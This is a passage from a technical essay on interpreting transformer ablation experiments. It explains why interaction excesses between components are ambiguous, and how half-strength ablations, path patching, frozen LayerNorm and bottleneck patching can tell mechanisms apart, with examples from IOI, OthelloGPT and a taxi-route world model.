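Measurements in real models are just as ambiguous. In the IOI circuit, the name movers have a positive excess both with their backups and with the heads that suppress them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that INT, a single head's interaction with the rest of the model, can mislead in the same way. INT is positive for both induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7, but their excesses with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

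The sign can even vary within one layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated three rows of an MLP output matrix in SmolLM2-1.7B, two at a time, and measured the relative increase in prediction loss.

| Rows | Sum of separate increases | Joint increase | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

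All three rows write to the residual stream at the same point, and the same later layers process the result, so the sign of an interaction depends on more than where the effects meet. Rows 161 and 749, whose joint ablation is almost harmless, point in more similar directions than any other pair among the layer's 200 largest rows. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation that they write opposite signals that normally cancel. Tzanakakis and colleagues say that explaining the result would require experiments on the activations between the rows and the output.

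### Networks that no index can tell apart

Every dividend, Shapley value, interaction index and ablation excess depends only on v, the network's score for each set of working components. Two networks with the same v therefore have the same value of every index, however different their wiring, and taking more samples or adding higher-order terms cannot distinguish them.

Here are three such networks, where a and b are the strengths of two components, normally 1:

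- a capped channel, with score min(1, a + b)
- a maximum, with score max(a, b)
- a backup, with score a + (1 − a) × b, where the second component makes up for whatever the first fails to supply

All three score 1 when at least one component works and 0 otherwise, so no index computed from full ablations can distinguish them. This holds even though both components in the first write into a shared channel, while the backup in the third responds directly to the other component.

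Adding the suspected bottleneck to the list of components does not solve the problem. In the three-head example, the score is 1 when C and at least one of A and B are working. C supplies A and B in the original description, but the scores would be the same if C collected their outputs, or if it exchanged nothing with them and acted as a switch on the final output. The order of the layers can rule out some of these possibilities, since a head in layer 2 cannot collect the output of a head in layer 9, but that information comes from the architecture, not from v.

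Weakening both components instead of removing them distinguishes the three networks. With both at half strength, the capped channel still scores 1 because 0.5 + 0.5 reaches the cap. The network that takes the maximum scores 0.5. The backup network scores 0.75 because the first component supplies 0.5 and the weakened backup supplies half of the missing 0.5. The experimenter has to weaken both components because halving just one leaves the score at 1 in all three networks.

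Halving a component's output is the same as using a different baseline, so the new information comes from comparing two value functions. The comparison can rule out particular mechanisms, but it cannot identify one uniquely, because we could always construct another network that gives the same results at every ablation strength the experimenter has tried.

### When the bottleneck is on the list of components

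Including a real bottleneck among the analysed units can also make an interaction disappear. For example, Erramilli used Tracr to compile an "A followed by B" detector, and describing it requires a pair term only when the list of components omits the finished detector. Erramilli tested two versions, one storing the result as a number and the other as true or false, on all 243 possible sequences of the symbols A, B and C. A control program that reports a property of the current symbol was additive with either list.

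An additive model of the inputs explains only about half of the variation in the detector. To see why, let x be 1 if the previous symbol is A and y be 1 if the current symbol is B, so the detector is xy. If the symbols are independent and equally likely, the best additive prediction is x/3 + y/3 − 1/9. Its variance is 4/81, and the detector's is 8/81.

Erramilli also tested whether the programs use the detector. Ablating its variables just before the output lowered the R² of the output from 1.00 to about −0.05 for the numeric version and −0.51 for the true-or-false version. The second figure is an artefact of the ablation, which sets both "true" and "false" to zero, a state that never occurs in normal operation. Erramilli then rebuilt the detector from its inputs and wrote it back. The additive reconstruction restored the output's R² to only about 0.55, while the reconstruction with pair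 terms restored it to 1.00.

The additive version had reproduced 93% of the variation in the true-or-false detector's variables, mostly because it got the common negative case right. A good fit to an intermediate variable can therefore miss the rare cases that matter to the output. The edits came right before the output, so they test only the link between the detector and the output. Erramilli does not claim that an edit in an earlier layer would work as well.

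These fits compare different inputs, but the lesson also applies to ablation. On an input where A precedes B, removing either "previous symbol is A" or "current symbol is B" switches the detector off, and removing both has no further effect, so E = −1. If the detector is the only unit on the list, there is no pair to measure. A lack of interactions among the listed components can therefore mean that one of them already combines the features that interact.

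### What the number does support

A large excess shows that the effects are not separable for the chosen score, baseline and prompts, so we cannot reproduce the four scores by giving each component a fixed value. The excess also sets a minimum error for any additive model. The discrete derivative of such a model is zero, but that of the measured scores is −E, so the model's four errors, combined with the same plus and minus signs, must make up the difference. At least one error must therefore have a magnitude of |E|/4 or more. For the name movers and negative name movers, whose excess is 1.83, every additive model is wrong by at least about 0.46 logits in at least one of the four states.

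If the excess keeps its sign on fresh prompts, under a second baseline and under a second score, researchers have good reason not to use the effects of removing each component separately to predict the effect of removing both. Knowing this can help them avoid deleting both components on the basis of their separate effects, even if nobody knows the mechanism.

All components of a transformer share some bottleneck, because their effects on the answer pass through the final residual stream and its rescaling. A claim about a shared bottleneck is therefore informative only if it names a much smaller quantity z, such as one direction in the stream, one head's output or one position in the text. If A and B affect the score only through z, then holding z at its intact value should cancel the damage from ablating A, B or both. This prediction can fail, and testing it requires running the experiment,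 not just calculating from v.

### Testing a suspected bottleneck

The most direct test is to patch the intermediate z: ablate the components, restore z to its intact value and see whether the score recovers. Tzanakakis and colleagues ran a version of this test on one MLP row in GENERator, a DNA language model. They suspected that the row mattered because of its output at the first position of the sequence.

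| Change to the row's contribution | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.385 |
| Removed at every position | 8.754 |
| Removed only at the first position | 8.722 |
| Removed everywhere except the first position | 6.386 |
| Removed everywhere, then restored at the first position | 6.386 |
| Removed everywhere, then restored at a matched later position | 8.754 |

Removing the contribution at one position causes nearly all the damage, restoring it there repairs the damage, and restoring it at the control position has no effect. This is strong evidence for a narrow route, although it comes from a single row in a single model. The first position also received 37.9% of the model's attention, 33 times an even share. But the researchers did not manipulate attention, so the experiment does not show how the effect reaches the rest of the sequence. The same design would work for a pair of components,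 with z restored after the joint ablation.

A second control shows how easy it is to over-interpret such effects. Without the row, the share of G and C letters in the DNA the model generated fell from 42% to 31%. The share fell in the same way when Tzanakakis and colleagues replaced the row with a random direction, scaled to do the same damage to the loss, so the drop does not show that the row controls the balance of letters.

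The result is also weaker evidence when z is large, because restoring the entire final residual stream repairs any ablation in any network. A study should therefore report the size of z and how much the score recovers with a control of the same size. Even then, an effect on the output is not enough to show what z represents. Erramilli notes that a direction can steer a model's behaviour without representing the concept in question.

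Path patching can distinguish mechanisms that have the same excess, because it changes what one component sends to another without changing its other connections. In the suppression example, suppose we ablate the writer but still send the suppressor the writer's normal output. The suppressor still removes 1, so the score falls from 1 to −1, making the writer's effect 2. The excess becomes 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, which shows that the interaction came from the connection between the two. In the capped network, neither head receives anything from the other, so there is no connection to cut and the excess remains +1.

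All four networks below have an intact score of 1 and an excess of +1.

| Measurement | Capped channel | Maximum | Backup | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Score with both at half strength | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Excess with the connection between them cut | +1 (none to cut) | +1 (none to cut) | 0 | 0 |

In a real transformer, the number of paths grows quickly with depth, and every component's output mixes with signals that bypassed it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues connect this to a known problem in causal inference, where standard experiments cannot recover the effect along one path alone if a variable lies both on that path and on a route around it. The residual stream creates this situation for every component.

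**Freezing LayerNorm.** LayerNorm rescales the residual stream, which can create an excess between components that have nothing else in common. Suppose A and B each write 2 towards the right answer, and the rest of the network writes 3 in a perpendicular direction. The stream then has a length of √(4² + 3²) = 5. If rescaling divides by this length, the score is 4/5 = 0.80. With one of them ablated, the score is 2/√13, or about 0.55, and with both ablated it is 0. The excess is about +0.31, which looks like partial redundancy. If we hold the divisor at 5 in every run, the scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the excess is 0.

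An experimenter can fix the final rescaling at its value in the intact network, then do the same for the rescaling steps inside the layers. Any excess that disappears came from a stage that all components share. The rest needs another explanation, as did most of the growth in the IOI backups that Gong and colleagues studied. Fixing the rescaling puts the network in an artificial state, so the results with and without this change are worth reporting.

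If a large interaction comes from a shared bottleneck, control components with similar depth and individual ablation effects should not show the same excess. For example, Gong and colleagues found that a random set of heads, equal in number to the name movers and backups combined, had roughly additive effects. If the controls interact just as strongly, the cause is probably something general, such as rescaling or a failing network.

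Besides checking whether the output score saturates, an experimenter can measure the effects at z itself. In the capped example, the total entering the channel is 2 with both heads, 1 with one and 0 with neither, so the excess there is 0. The channel's output is 1, 1 and 0, so the excess there is +1. The interaction must therefore arise inside the channel. Measuring at z in a language model requires a reliable way to read z from the activations, usually a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to recover a quantity from them.

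### Many heuristics or one model

The same problem affects the dispute over whether a network relies on many separate heuristics or on one coherent model of its subject. The calculations above show that we can't safely assume that separate heuristics will have additive effects or that a coherent model will produce interactions.

Separate rules can interact. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes a rule that marks squares B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player moves at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule misfires if B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers eventually reach the right answer. Suppose the misfiring rule lowers the right answer's score by 1, and a later rule adds 1 back only when the first rule misfires. Removing the misfiring rule changes nothing, because the correction also stops. Removing the correcting rule lowers the score by 1, and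 removing both changes nothing. The joint drop is 0 and the separate drops sum to 1, so the excess is −1, even though the network contains only local rules. If the second rule added 1 regardless, the two would be independent and the excess would be 0. The paper notes that some of the cancellation in OthelloGPT happens in parallel, so one rule is not really correcting another.

A coherent model can also look additive. If many components contribute evidence to one estimate, such as the position of a piece, and the output depends linearly on that estimate, every pair of contributors has an excess of 0, as in the uncapped channel.

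The evidence for heuristics is strongest in arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues ablated one type of rule at a time, and also ablated the neurons for all the rules that applied to a particular prompt. The second ablation reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they checked. The prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than the prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This is what we would expect if the answer depends on the sum of many small contributions.

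These experiments show that the rules matter in the cases where they should, but not that the rules act independently. They compare the joint effect of one set of neurons with the joint effect of another set, rather than with the sum of the neurons' individual effects.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that a network that seemed to lack a coherent model has one. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their best model predicted legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was tangled, and they concluded that the model was far from having learned the real map. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same model and found representations of almost every intersection. A simple readout at layer 18 identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

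They also tested whether the model uses this map. They changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model's next move would reach the destination from there. This worked on at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though one success per intersection is a lenient standard. For streets, they inserted an intersection and a move, then checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

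The model's mistakes came mainly from interference. It stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping directions, so a weak position signal can activate the wrong one. On difficult routes, 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. The model's poor behaviour therefore did not show that its map was poor. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it, and the same limit applies to v.

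Ablation would probably give a confusing picture of this model. It computes its current position from several of its past position estimates, which may partly duplicate one another and produce positive excesses. A "goal compass" encodes the direction from the current position to the destination, so it may depend on the position estimate and produce negative excesses. The results also depend on what is scored. Ablating the compass leaves moves legal but severely impairs the model's ability to reach distant destinations, so an experimenter who scored only legality would conclude that the compass does very little.

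Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models to predict Othello moves and argue that all of them learned the board layout. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and the board features were highly similar across models. These results are evidence that the models represent the board, but they provide little evidence about how the models compute that representation.

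The two positions could both be right. The Othello researchers who argue for heuristics acknowledge that probes can read the board from the model's activations, and that editing the activations to represent a different board shifts the model's predicted moves in line with the new board. They claim that many local rules compute the board. A network could therefore have both a large collection of heuristics and a shared representation that the heuristics build and later layers use.

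It is also unclear how different a collection of rules is from an algorithm. A reader argues in a comment on their post that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local tests if all its tests ran at once. On this view, the question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. Another comment points out that the straightforward method of tracking the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it almost has to work in parallel. Neither comment proves that the model has such an algorithm, but both make it harder to infer from the many local rules that it lacks one.

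Othello-GPT would be a good model for combining these tests. An experimenter could ablate pairs of neurons that help determine the same square and calculate the excess from both the probe's raw score for that square and the logit of a move that depends on it. Near-zero excesses at the probe and large ones at the move would suggest that separate rules contribute to a shared board representation. Restoring that representation after each ablation would then show whether the damage passes through it.
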